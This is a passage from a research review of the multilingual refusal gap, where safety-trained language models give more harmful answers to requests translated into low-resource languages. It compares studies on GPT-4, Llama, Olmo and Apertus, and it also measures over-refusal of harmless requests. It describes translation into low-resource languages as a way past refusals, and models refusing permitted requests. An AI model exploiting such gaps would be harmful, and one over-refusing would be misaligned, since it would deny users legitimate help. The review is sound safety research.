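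None of these studies repeated that test with different languages, but the same arithmetic applies. Dag and colleagues found a related problem when they used a scaling law fitted to small multilingual models to predict the results of a larger model. The errors were largest for languages whose text had been repeated many times, and accounting for repetition cut the typical error from 0.316 to 0.173.

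### What refusal studies need to report

A refusal study that reports only "1% Swahili" could be describing very different models. The dataset used in *ATLAS* contains about 770 million distinct Swahili tokens and 2.8 trillion English tokens. The table shows how three possible training runs would use that Swahili text.

| Swahili share | Total tokens | Swahili tokens | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.65 |
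| 1% | 1 trillion | 10 billion | 13 |
| 5% | 20 billion | 1 billion | 1.3 |

The two runs with a 1% share differ twentyfold in Swahili tokens. The run with the largest share has a tenth as many Swahili tokens as the trillion-token run, although most of the Swahili in the latter is repeated text. A refusal study therefore needs to report the total number of tokens and, for each language, the share, the number of tokens and how many of those are distinct. It also needs to list the languages included alongside the one being studied, because adding text in other Bantu languages could improve a model's Swahili without adding any Swahili. A change in Swahili refusals would then seem unrelated to pretraining text.

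Repetition could mislead researchers in the opposite direction. Suppose a team doubles the Swahili share by going from 20 passes to 40 and finds that the model refuses no more often. The extra passes may not have improved the model's Swahili, in which case the result would not count against the idea that weak command of Swahili causes the refusal gap. The team would have to measure Swahili competence before and after the change.

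A more direct way to test whether a model understands harmful requests is to give it harmless requests of similar length and difficulty and check whether it follows them. Loss alone is not sufficient, as the 7-point gap between two models with the same English loss shows, and neither are benchmarks on which a model does little better than guessing. The more direct test requires a model with some training in following instructions, and Foroutan and colleagues did not study training after pretraining because they lacked the computing power. Anyone using their models to study refusal would have to add both instruction training and safety training, with the same examples for every model.

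## Experiments that change the pretraining languages and then test refusal

Pretraining from scratch is expensive, so researchers who want to change a model's languages usually continue pretraining an existing model on new text. A few have then tested the safety of the resulting models. Shen and colleagues were the first to argue in detail that the refusal gap originates in pretraining. But most of their evidence comes from safety training, and their one comparison of pretraining data added no text in the low-resource languages they tested. In a later experiment, continued pretraining on a new language weakened a model's English refusals, but the researchers did not test refusal in the new language.

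### GPT-4 in 18 languages

Shen and colleagues first tested GPT-4 in 2023. They used NLLB, an open translation model, to translate harmful requests into nine high-resource and nine low-resource languages, and they used GPT-4 itself as the grader. In the high-resource languages, the harmful rate never exceeded 2% and the following rate never fell below 98%. The table gives the low-resource results in percent, and its last column is the product of the other two.

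| Language | Harmful rate (of relevant responses) | Following rate | Harmful answers (of all requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 38 | 72 | 27 |
| Javanese | 34 | 79 | 27 |
| Hausa | 32 | 76 | 24 |
| Maori | 32 | 74 | 24 |
| Kamba | 28 | 65 | 18 |
| Luo | 28 | 75 | 21 |
| Urdu | 27 | 72 | 19 |
| Armenian | 26 | 82 | 21 |
| Halh Mongolian | 25 | 72 | 18 |

Across the nine languages, the harmful rate averages 30.0% and the following rate averages 74.1%, although the paper's introduction gives 35% and 80%. These figures are for an old model, and Marx and Dunaiski found that single translated requests were mostly ineffective against newer models.

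Across the nine languages, the correlation between GPT-4's following rate and its harmful rate is about 0.05. Igbo, Urdu and Mongolian, for example, have the same following rate but harmful rates of 38%, 27% and 25%. If GPT-4 missed the harm in requests because it understood the language poorly, the harmful rate should tend to be higher where the following rate is lower. The lack of such a pattern is only weak evidence against this explanation, because the following rate is a crude measure of comprehension and varies little among these languages.

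### Equal amounts of safety data in every language

OpenAI does not disclose how it trained GPT-4, so Shen and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They translated HH-RLHF, an English dataset of human preferences between pairs of responses, into the other nine of their ten test languages. The high-resource group was English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French, and the low-resource group was Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu. They trained the base model on all ten languages together, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning. They also tested Llama 2 Chat, Meta's safety-trained version.

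| Version of Llama 2 | Harmful rate, high | Harmful rate, low | Following rate, high | Following rate, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.4 | 80.4 | 33.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.4 | 70.6 | 37.8 | 28.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 66.0 | 78.0 | 33.8 | 23.6 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 35.6 | 57.0 | 90.8 | 36.8 |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered the harmful rate by 20.0 points in the high-resource languages and 9.8 points in the low-resource ones. Meta's training lowered it by 41.8 and 23.4 points, respectively. The paper's reductions for the high-resource languages are 3 points larger, apparently because its authors subtracted from a starting rate of 80.4 instead of 77.4.

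Shen and colleagues argue that the gap cannot come from an imbalance in their safety data, because they used the same examples in every language. The base model shows almost no gap, but one appears after safety training on this balanced data. They conclude that the model probably saw too little text in low-resource languages during pretraining to benefit from the safety examples.

The base model's similar harmful rates across languages do not help identify the cause of the later gap. The model had not yet been trained to refuse, so its harmful rate would be high in every language whether the gap came from missing safety examples or from weak command of the language.

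The gap after balanced training is better evidence, but the two groups overlap heavily, which the averages don't show. The next table lists the harmful rate in each language before and after supervised fine-tuning.

| Language | Group | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | High | 86 | 52 | 34 |
| Spanish | High | 79 | 54 | 25 |
| Hausa | Low | 89 | 69 | 20 |
| Chinese | High | 76 | 59 | 17 |
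| Portuguese | High | 76 | 60 | 16 |
| Igbo | Low | 82 | 70 | 12 |
| Mongolian | Low | 83 | 73 | 10 |
| French | High | 70 | 62 | 8 |
| Urdu | Low | 74 | 68 | 6 |
| Kamba | Low | 74 | 73 | 1 |

Hausa improved more than Chinese, Portuguese or French. English accounts for much of the high-resource languages' advantage. Without English, their average reduction falls from 20.0 to 16.5 points. English is also the only one of the ten languages in which the model learned from the original examples rather than machine translations.

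Translation quality is therefore a rival explanation. The safety data was balanced in quantity, but NLLB had less text to learn from in Kamba than in Spanish, so its Kamba translations were probably worse. Even a model that knew Kamba very well would learn little from garbled refusals. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that translation adds noise to their grades, but it also affected what the model learned.

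They also trained separate copies of the model, each on a single language. Supervised training in Kamba barely changed the harmful rate in Kamba, which went from 74% to 75%. Supervised training in English halved the English rate, from 86% to 43%, but had little effect in other languages. The French rate rose from 70% to 76%, and the average in the low-resource languages fell from 80.4% to 79.6%. The pretraining explanation predicts the Kamba result, but bad translations could also produce it.

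The training method doesn't seem to explain the high harmful rate in the low-resource languages. The rate was 70.6% with low-rank adaptation, which the researchers used for most of these experiments, and 70.0% when they trained all the weights. Low-rank adaptation trains only a small set of added weights, which might not have been enough for a model to learn new behaviour in a language that was rare in its pretraining data.

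The absolute rates are also hard to trust. In English, Llama 2 Chat had a harmful rate of 30% and a following rate of 89%, so it gave harmful answers to about 27% of all requests. Deng and colleagues found a rate of 0.6% for Llama 2 Chat with MultiJail. The requests differed, but the grading probably also contributed to the gap. Shen and colleagues told their grader to label any on-topic engagement with a request as harmful, which could include safe advice about a dangerous subject.

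In the low-resource languages, the model gave harmful answers to an average of 19.9% of all requests both before and after the supervised training. After training, it refused a larger share of the requests it followed, but it also followed more requests.

### A reward model that guesses

Reinforcement learning did worse than supervised fine-tuning, and Shen and colleagues traced the problem to their reward model. Its training minimises

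loss = −log sigmoid(R(preferred) − R(rejected))

where R is the score that the model gives a response, so the loss falls as the preferred response's score rises above the other's. The researchers then checked how often the reward model gave the preferred response the higher score, where guessing would be right half the time. It was right for 63.3% of pairs in the high-resource languages and 49.4% in the low-resource ones. A technique designed to make reward models more consistent raised these figures only to 65.9% and 49.9%.

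Scores unrelated to harm cannot teach a model which requests to refuse, but the reward model's near-chance accuracy explains only part of the result. The researchers began reinforcement learning from the supervised fine-tuned model, and its harmful rate then rose from 70.6% to 78.0% in the low-resource languages and from 57.4% to 66.0% in the high-resource ones. Even training with a reward model that was right 63% of the time made the model less safe.

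Shen and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to scarce pretraining text, but translation could also cause it. If a translation blurs the difference between a refusal and a harmful answer, no reward model can identify which one people preferred. Fluent speakers could check this by choosing between the translated responses. If their choices matched the original English labels, the translations would have kept the difference, and the reward model's poor performance in the language would be the more likely cause.

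### Llama 2 compared with ALMA

Shen and colleagues' only direct test of pretraining compares Llama 2 with ALMA, a version of Llama 2 trained further to improve its translation. They gave both models the same supervised safety training in ten languages.

| Model after safety training | Group | Harmful rate | Following rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Low | 70.6 | 28.2 |
| ALMA | Low | 68.2 | 29.8 |
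| Llama 2 | High | 57.4 | 37.8 |
| ALMA | High | 55.0 | 40.0 |

ALMA's harmful rate is 2.4 points lower in both groups, and its following rate is 1.6 points higher in the low-resource languages and 2.2 points higher in the high-resource ones. The gap in harmful rates between the two groups is therefore 13.2 points for both models, though Shen and colleagues take the results as evidence that adding low-resource text to pretraining can reduce the gap.

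ALMA's training data makes that reading even harder to defend. In the first of two training stages, Xu, Kim and colleagues (*A Paradigm Shift in Machine Translation*, 2023) continued pretraining Llama 2 on up to 20 billion tokens, of which 22% were Russian, 20% German, 19% Chinese, 17% English, 14% Czech and 8% Icelandic. None of the five low-resource languages in the refusal test was among them.

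The confusion seems to come from Flores-200, a collection of translated sentences that covers many low-resource languages. Shen and colleagues say that ALMA was trained on it, but Xu and colleagues used Flores-200 only in their second stage, when they taught the model to translate, and only for the languages they studied. The version in the refusal test is labelled "Pretrain", which suggests that it had not been through that stage.

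The comparison therefore shows what happened in Hausa or Urdu when a model received more text in other languages. The small improvement could come from cross-lingual transfer, more training or chance. If the researchers used all 520 AdvBench requests, a following rate of 28% would leave about 147 relevant responses per language. The standard error of the difference between two five-language averages would then be roughly 2.4 points, as large as the difference itself.

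Competence improved greatly in the languages that Xu and colleagues added. Averaged over translation from English into the five other languages, ALMA's score on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, rose from 68.9 to 84.7 after the first stage alone. The refusal test did not include Icelandic, which would have been a particularly good test language because Llama 2 translated into it very badly before this training. Chinese was the only language in the test, other than English, in which ALMA was trained on new text. A larger fall in the harmful rate for Chinese than for French would suggest that text in a language helps refusal in that language, but Shen and colleagues report only group averages for ALMA.

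### Adding safety weights back after Chinese pretraining

In *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) changed the order of pretraining and safety training. They continued pretraining the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, then fine-tuned some versions on about 80,000 Chinese prompts and responses written by GPT-4.

They also tried to transfer Meta's chat and safety training without repeating it. Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat have the same structure, so subtracting the weights of one from the other gives the change that Meta's training made:

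chat vector = weights of Llama 2 Chat − weights of Llama 2

They added this difference to the weights of the Chinese model. To test safety, they used 200 Chinese requests in each of seven categories and had GPT-3.5 grade the responses. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses, averaged over the seven categories, and the percentage of responses written in Chinese.

| Training steps, in order | Unsafe, average | Unsafe, insults | Unsafe, crime | In Chinese |
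|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Chinese text, fine-tuning | 21.4 | 66.0 | 37.5 | 99.9 |
| Llama 2 Chat, Chinese text, fine-tuning | 7.9 | 13.0 | 14.5 | 99.9 |
| Llama 2, Chinese text, chat vector | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.0 | 62.6 |
| Llama 2, Chinese text, fine-tuning, chat vector | 3.4 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 100 |

Starting from Llama 2 Chat instead of the base model cut the average unsafe rate from 21.4% to 7.9%, so much of Meta's safety training survived the Chinese training and applied to Chinese requests. Adding the chat vector at the end instead cut the rate to 3.4%, with the same Chinese text and fine-tuning. This suggests that training in Chinese overwrote part of the safety training when the safety training came first.

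Fine-tuning, rather than pretraining, could have caused the damage. A second test by Huang and colleagues avoids this problem because it includes models without any fine-tuning. The researchers had the models continue Chinese text that tended to provoke toxic language, and scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 1. The average was 0.16 for the base model after Chinese pretraining, 0.11 for Llama 2 Chat after the same pretraining, and 0.07 when they added the chat vector after pretraining. The order of the steps again made a difference, although avoiding toxic language is not the same as refusing a request.

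Huang and colleagues do not report the unsafe rate in Chinese for Llama 2 Chat without any Chinese training in their safety test, so the results cannot show whether more Chinese text raised or lowered refusal in Chinese. If that rate was 3%, the additional training made the model less safe, but if it was 15%, the training made the model safer.

Another reason for doubt is that more than a third of the responses from the version with the chat vector but no fine-tuning were not in Chinese. With the full chat vector, another Chinese adaptation of Llama had an average unsafe rate of 0.7%, but only 20.9% of its responses were in Chinese, and many of the others were in English. With half of the vector, nearly all of its responses were in Chinese and the unsafe rate rose to 16.2%. Halving the vector also halves the safety training in it, so these results do not show that answering in Chinese caused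 the rise. The developers had also released a fine-tuned version of this adaptation. When Huang and colleagues added half of the vector to the fine-tuned version, all of its responses were in Chinese and only 0.4% were unsafe.

### Losing English refusals while learning another language

The closest recent experiment used languages with much less text. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates* (2025), Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues started with OLMo 2 Instruct, an open model that already had instruction and safety training. They continued pretraining a separate copy for each of Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo, using 200 million tokens of ordinary text in that language.

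This training can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities as it learns something new. To limit it, the researchers ran 500 English examples through the model and scored each weight by its size and by how active its input was. They then froze whole columns of weights, choosing the half with the highest combined scores, and trained the rest. The table compares this method with training all the weights. Safety is the average score on a set of English tests, where 1 is best, and translation is the average score from English into the new language, where 100 is best.

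| Version of OLMo 2 | Safety, 7B | Translation, 7B | Safety, 13B | Translation, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new text | 0.851 | 20.1 | 0.821 | 22.4 |
| All weights trained | 0.797 | 30.7 | 0.737 | 33.6 |
| Half of the weights frozen | 0.850 | 31.0 | 0.805 | 34.1 |

Training on ordinary text in a new language, with no harmful instructions added, weakened safety in English. But models that improved almost equally at translation had quite different safety scores, so the loss of safety was not necessary for learning the language. The choice of which weights to freeze also mattered. When the researchers froze a random half of the columns, the smaller model's safety score was 0.835.

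Training on more Igbo, the only language for which the amount of text varied, reduced safety further. With all weights trained, the smaller model's English safety score was 0.835 after 20 million tokens and 0.816 after 200 million. The drop also varied by language, but not in the same way for both models. The smaller model's score fell most after training on Nepali, and the larger model's fell most after Hausa, to 0.657.

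The share of English instructions that the smaller model followed exactly also fell, from 67.5% to 45.6%, a much larger drop than in safety. The new text was plain prose without the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, and Yamaguchi and colleagues argue that training on this format can damage a chat model's behaviour. The lower safety score may be part of a general decline in the model's ability to respond as an assistant.

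Other work suggests that fine-tuning, as well as pretraining, can affect safety across languages. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which fine-tuning safety-trained models on new or invented languages weakened their safety even when all the examples were harmless. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) reports that fine-tuning two models on ordinary instructions in a single language increased their unsafe responses on MultiJail.

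Yamaguchi and colleagues tested safety only in English, so the effect on refusals in Igbo or Hausa is unknown. Suppose a model understands 30% of harmful Igbo requests, refuses half of those, and gives harmful answers to the rest. Its harmful-answer rate is then 15%. If training on Igbo text raises comprehension to 60% and forgetting lowers refusal of understood requests to 40%, the harmful-answer rate rises to 36%. Better comprehension alone would raise it to 30%. A researcher who saw only the 15% and 36% rates could not tell how much of the increase came from comprehension and how much from forgetting.

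Some studies of language adaptation evaluate models in the new language on safety tasks that do not test refusal. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (2024) reports gains of up to 20 points across seven languages on one such task, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common false beliefs.

Developers of regional models also change too much at once for outsiders to isolate the effect of new text. Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-LION*, continued pretraining two models on 200 billion tokens, of which 55% were in Southeast Asian languages, 25% in English and 20% in computer code. They found that this weakened the models' ability to follow instructions, even with the English text included. They then restored that ability with two rounds of fine-tuning, preference training and several mergers with other models. A refusal test of the finished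 models would measure the combined effect of all these steps. Merging may also restore some safe behaviour. *BYOL* (2026), on adapting models to low-resource languages, reports that merging helps preserve how the original model handles bias and toxicity in English, but is unlikely to guarantee safety in other languages.

### Language share from the start of pretraining

A literature search found no study that trained models from scratch with different language shares, gave them the same safety training and then tested refusal. *Exploring Polyglot Harmony* (2025) is based on more than 300 experiments with different language proportions, but these measured how well the models learned each language. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) varied the safety content of the pretraining data and tested the models on harmful requests. After fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, the harmful-answer rate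 nearly quadrupled in models with standard pretraining and rose only slightly in those with safer pretraining data. The content of pretraining data can therefore affect how well refusals last, but this result doesn't show whether language shares have a similar effect.

Without such a study, nobody knows whether a larger share of Hausa in the pretraining data makes safety training in Hausa more effective, or whether it helps refusals learned in English transfer to Hausa. The effect might also depend on the starting share. *Exploring Polyglot Harmony* reports that a language benefits less from text in other languages as its own share grows, so an experiment that tests only two shares could miss the range where the effect is largest.

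A first test could use continued pretraining, which takes less compute than pretraining from scratch, as long as safety training comes afterwards. Researchers could train one copy of the base version of Llama 2 on 200 million tokens of Hausa and another on 200 million tokens of English, then give both the same safety training and test them in Hausa. The English copy would be a control for the effect of additional training alone. To measure the effect of Hausa safety examples separately, researchers could repeat the experiment with and without such examples, using ones that fluent speakers had checked.

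The experiment would require modest computation. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 million tokens in about ten hours, which raised its English-to-Hausa translation score from 24.4 to 38.6. But text at the end of pretraining can affect a model differently from the same text mixed in throughout. A positive result would show that more Hausa text can improve refusal, but not what share of Hausa a developer should choose when training a new model.

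## Experiments that change the language of safety training

Researchers can also leave a model's pretraining as it is and change only its safety examples. If a model learns from Swahili examples to refuse harmful requests in Swahili, its command of Swahili was good enough to learn this. This would not prove that missing examples caused the gap in refusals, because extra safety training might make up for a weakness from pretraining. Researchers also have to check for over-refusal, because a model could give fewer harmful answers by refusing nearly everything in Swahili.

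### Harmful, local and harmless versions of a request

Neuwinger and colleagues ran the broadest of these experiments, with training data in 44 languages and tests in 60. They made the harmful requests and harmless counterparts in their dataset, MSafeTemp, by filling the gaps in translated templates. A language model is less likely to refuse to translate a template than a full request, because the template contains nothing harmful.

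Some templates also have a third version with local references. For each language, a language model writes a "cultural card" listing relevant groups, organisations and events, so a request about an extremist movement can name one that speakers of the language would know. Another language model checks the templates and the finished requests. In a small study covering 11 languages, safety experts rated the requests 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness and agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels.

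Neuwinger and colleagues drew their training data from 2,000 harmful requests in WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, and kept another 500 from it for testing. Their second test uses 200 requests from HarmBench, a separate benchmark.

### Released models before the new training

The table gives the percentage of harmful answers from three released models.

| Model | HarmBench, original English | HarmBench, translated | WildGuardMix, English templates | WildGuardMix, translated templates |
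|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 4.1 | 10.7 |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 4.3 | 14.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 11.9 | 5.6 |

The HarmBench columns compare original English requests with translations of requests rebuilt from templates, so they mix the effects of language and templates. The WildGuardMix columns avoid this because their English requests also come from filled templates. In both tests, Olmo and Apertus were less safe outside English, and Llama was safer.

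Over-refusal changes how these results look. The next table gives harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests on the WildGuardMix test, in percent.

| Language | Olmo, harmful | Olmo, over-refusal | Apertus, harmful | Apertus, over-refusal | Llama, harmful | Llama, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.1 | 7.5 | 4.3 | 41.4 | 11.9 | 1.3 |
| Dutch | 8.2 | 8.1 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 1.2 | 50.2 |
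| Hungarian | 10.6 | 6.3 | 18.7 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 46.8 |
| Japanese | 12.9 | 4.2 | 16.7 | 3.7 | 14.1 | 2.2 |
| Swahili | 19.1 | 0.1 | 17.0 | 3.4 | 9.5 | 2.6 |

Apertus refused 41.4% of the harmless English requests but no more than 5.4% in the other four languages. Its low harmful-answer rate in English therefore comes at least partly from refusing more requests overall. Llama gave few harmful answers in Dutch and Hungarian, but it also refused about half of the harmless requests in those languages. The amount of text in a language does not explain this pattern well. Dutch has far more text online than Swahili, yet Llama's results in Swahili are more like its English results than those in Dutch are.

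Most of the models gave fewer harmful answers to requests with local references than to generic ones. In a check on two models, Neuwinger and colleagues kept the wording fixed and filled the gaps with either local or generic terms. The two versions led to harmful answers about equally often, but only 40% to 45% of the requests that got a harmful answer in either version got one in both. Safety examples translated from English may therefore miss some local harms even when the model knows the language well.

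### Training Apertus, Olmo and Llama

Neuwinger and colleagues then trained smaller models from the same three families, which the developers had already safety-trained. In the supervised stage, the models learned from refusals of harmful requests, answers to harmless ones and a larger amount of general instruction data. In the second stage, direct preference optimisation, each model learned from pairs of responses that it had mostly generated itself. For Apertus, in 53,184 of the 58,272 pairs, the preferred response answered a harmless request and the rejected one refused it.

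The table gives the HarmBench results in percent. "Other" is the average over the other languages.

| Model and stage | Harmful, English | Harmful, other | Over-refusal, English | Over-refusal, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, before | 1.3 | 21.5 | 10.3 | 2.7 |
| After supervised training | 1.5 | 4.3 | 10.3 | 28.4 |
| After preference training | 0.3 | 2.9 | 10.1 | 19.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 9.9 | 15.9 | 6.4 | 4.5 |
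| After supervised training | 0.7 | 1.7 | 6.4 | 14.1 |
| After preference training | 0.2 | 2.0 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| Apertus 8B, before | 5.5 | 10.3 | 20.8 | 10.3 |
| After supervised training | 2.4 | 3.0 | 10.2 | 13.4 |
| After preference training | 0.9 | 1.4 | 6.2 | 6.3 |

Supervised training cut harmful answers outside English by at least 70% in all three models. In Olmo, over-refusal rose tenfold outside English but did not change in English. Preference training then reversed the whole increase in over-refusal in Apertus and most of it in Llama, but Olmo still refused a fifth of the harmless requests.

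The new safety data did not include sixteen of the test languages. The share of harmful answers in these languages still fell, from 11.0% to 2.3% in Apertus, from 15.1% to 3.3% in Olmo and from 16.0% to 2.1% in Llama. The final rates were at most 1.2 points higher than in the languages with safety examples. In Apertus, Zulu (9.7%) and Hausa (6.9%) account for most of the remaining difference, and the other fourteen languages average 1.4%. Several of these fourteen have close relatives in the training data, such as Croatian for Bosnian and Portuguese for Galician.

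A language can therefore gain from safety training without any safety examples of its own. But this comparison does not measure over-refusal.

### Over-refusal as a sign of weak discrimination

Olmo may have learned to refuse requests in other languages that mention alarming subjects, without understanding the requests well enough to tell which are harmful. The pretraining data fits this idea, since models with less non-English text had larger increases in over-refusal outside English after supervised training. The increase was 25.7 points in Olmo, 9.6 in Llama and 3.1 in Apertus. Olmo's developers trained it almost entirely on English. Meta reported about 8% multilingual text for Llama 3, and Apertus's developers report that about 40% of its text was not in English. Both models used about 15 trillion tokens, so Apertus had roughly five times as much non-English text as Llama 3.

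A rise in over-refusal alone does not show poor discrimination, because a model can become more cautious while telling requests apart just as well. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, offers a measure that separates the two:

discrimination = z(1 − harmful-answer rate) − z(over-refusal rate)

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. A model that refused harmful and harmless requests equally often would score zero. The table gives this score before the new training and after both stages.

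| Model | English, before | English, after | Other languages, before | Other languages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 3.5 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.8 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Apertus 8B | 2.4 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 3.7 |

Llama and Apertus got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in English and in other languages. Olmo improved only in English. In the other languages, it gave far fewer harmful answers, but mainly because it refused more requests of both kinds, as would be expected of a model with weak competence in those languages.

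The result is less clear on the WildGuardMix test, whose requests resemble the training data more closely. There, Olmo's discrimination outside English rose from 2.9 to 3.5, while Apertus's rose from 2.4 to 4.0 and Llama's from 2.7 to 4.4. The measure also counts any response other than a harmful answer as a refusal. If Olmo gave many irrelevant responses before the training, its starting score was too high, which may hide some improvement.

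The over-refusal figures are also uncertain. Human raters disputed about a third of the "harmless" labels. In addition, when Neuwinger and colleagues counted only full refusals in a check on Apertus and Llama, most of the over-refusal that came from supervised training disappeared, because the models had mostly given partial or hedged responses. The check did not include Olmo.

The three models also differ in ways unrelated to language share. Apertus received the full training set of about 2.26 million examples, while Olmo and Llama received a sample of 400,000. Olmo and Llama are the fairer comparison because the researchers used the same sample size and software for both. But they still differ in size, vocabulary and the other contents of their pretraining data, and much of each model's preference data came from its own responses.

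The models also differed in the safety training their developers had already given them, but this probably matters less. After supervised training, Apertus had almost the same over-refusal rate whether the researchers started from the base model (13.5%) or the finished one (13.4%). Olmo's rate was 32.4% instead of 28.4% when they started from an earlier stage of its developers' training. But with only three models, any other property that ranks them in the same order would fit the results equally well.

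Amharic gives a more direct comparison because both Apertus and Olmo received Amharic safety examples. Harmful answers in Amharic fell from 31.8% to 1.3% in Apertus but rose from 5.8% to 23.1% in Olmo. Olmo may have initially written Amharic too poorly to give many harmful answers, then learned from the harmless examples how to respond but not when to refuse. A grader with poor Amharic could also produce this result. Olmo's harmful answers did fall sharply in Yoruba and Swahili, so a model can sometimes learn to refuse in a language even with little pretraining text in it.

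### Training in one European language at a time

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, controlled the language of the safety examples more closely. Their dataset, RefusEU, has 2,889 harmful training requests in each of 12 European languages, and pairs every request with a refusal and a harmful answer. They started with versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B from which other developers had removed the ability to refuse, then used direct preference optimisation to restore it.

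The table gives the percentage of harmful answers. The high-resource group is English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The other group is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, all of which have far more text than Zulu or Hausa.

| Training languages | Examples | 8B, high-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
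| No new training | 0 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English | 2,889 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English examples alone are not enough. Their results support this for the 70B model, which still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak after English-only training. But the 8B model gave harmful answers less often on average after English-only training (2.5%) than after training in all twelve languages (3.5%).

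Neither comparison isolates the effect of language, because the English-only set has a twelfth as many examples as the full set. After English-only training, the share of the 8B model's responses in the language of the request also fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The model may have become safer in those languages partly by answering in English.

The researchers also trained separate copies of the 8B model on one language each, using the same number of examples for each. The copy trained on English gave harmful answers to an average of 2.5% of requests across the twelve languages, compared with 20.8% for the copy trained on Latvian. Transfer was very uneven. The model trained on English gave harmful answers to 6.2% of Latvian requests, while the one trained on Latvian gave them to 35.0% of English requests.

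After training on Latvian examples, 8.1% of the model's answers in Latvian were still harmful, slightly more than after training on English examples. If a lack of Latvian examples were the main cause of unsafe answers in Latvian, Latvian training should have reduced them the most. Czech and Slovenian examples did work a little better in their own languages than English ones. The Latvian result fits the idea that a model learns less from refusals in a language it knows less well, but language models wrote the examples and may have written worse ones in Latvian.

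Removing a model's refusals does not return it to its state before safety training. Meta had already trained these models to refuse, and a few thousand English examples may have been enough to bring back some of what they had learned in other languages. English examples might do much less for a model with no previous safety training.

Neuwinger and colleagues later ran MultiJail on a released version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with RefusEU. The model gave harmful answers to 0.0% of requests in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, compared with 4.3% for Meta's own version, although RefusEU contains none of these languages. But RefusEU has no harmless requests, so a model trained on it could learn to refuse almost everything.

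### English-only training in Gemma and Qwen

The results of English-only training also depend on the model. *Who Bridges Safety?* looked for neurons that contributed to refusals but not to ordinary answers, and traced the connections between them from layer to layer. It then trained only the weights along these connections, less than 1% of the total, using harmful requests and safe responses. One version used only English examples, and another added translations into other languages.

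| Model | Training languages | Harmful answers, AdvBench | Harmful answers, MultiJail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | English | 1.16% | 3.87% |
| Gemma 2 9B | English and others | 0.19% | 2.29% |
| Qwen3 8B | English | 5.88% | 23.39% |
| Qwen3 8B | English and others | 1.82% | 8.29% |

Gemma's rate on MultiJail was 12.32% before training, so most of the improvement came from English examples alone. The paper gives Qwen3's rate before training as 15.17% in one place and 28.11% in another, possibly because the figures for the two tests are swapped. It is therefore unclear whether English-only training made Qwen3 slightly safer, had no effect or made it less safe on MultiJail, but adding other languages clearly helped.

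Those additional examples also reduced harmful answers in languages they did not include. In another experiment, the researchers left out one language at a time when training Gemma, then tested the model in that language. Across five languages, harmful answers on MultiJail fell from an average of 10.1% to 3.9%. The reduction was largest in Korean and Nepali and smallest in Afrikaans, which started with the lowest rate. Bengali ended with the highest rate, 7.3%.

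A smaller study of Llama 2 7B Chat also supports training in several languages. In *MULBERE*, Dunca, Sharma and colleagues (2025) altered the model's internal activations to push it towards harmful answers while training it to refuse. English-only training raised the rate of harmful answers in English, Spanish and Mandarin but lowered it in Korean, Arabic, Greek and Vietnamese. Training in six languages lowered the rate from 5.9% to 0.1% in Greek and from 5.8% to 0.4% in Vietnamese, although neither language was among the six.

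Dunca and colleagues alternated the safety training with ordinary chat examples. The rate in Mandarin was 2.0% when the chat examples were in English and 5.7% when they were machine-translated, and the researchers suspect that poor translations caused the difference. Their automatic grader was inaccurate in Swahili and Amharic, so the low rates in those languages are weak evidence.

### Refusal without the ability to write it

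Shen and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety training can do little about a gap that originates in pretraining, but these results count against that as a general rule. The pathway training in *Who Bridges Safety?* lowered Llama 3.1 8B's harmful-answer rate on AdvBench from 48.6% to 1.4% in Swahili and from 40.1% to 2.1% in Bengali. However, Shen and colleagues used Llama 2, which was pretrained on much less multilingual text, so safety training may repair the gap only once a model has learned a minimum of the language.

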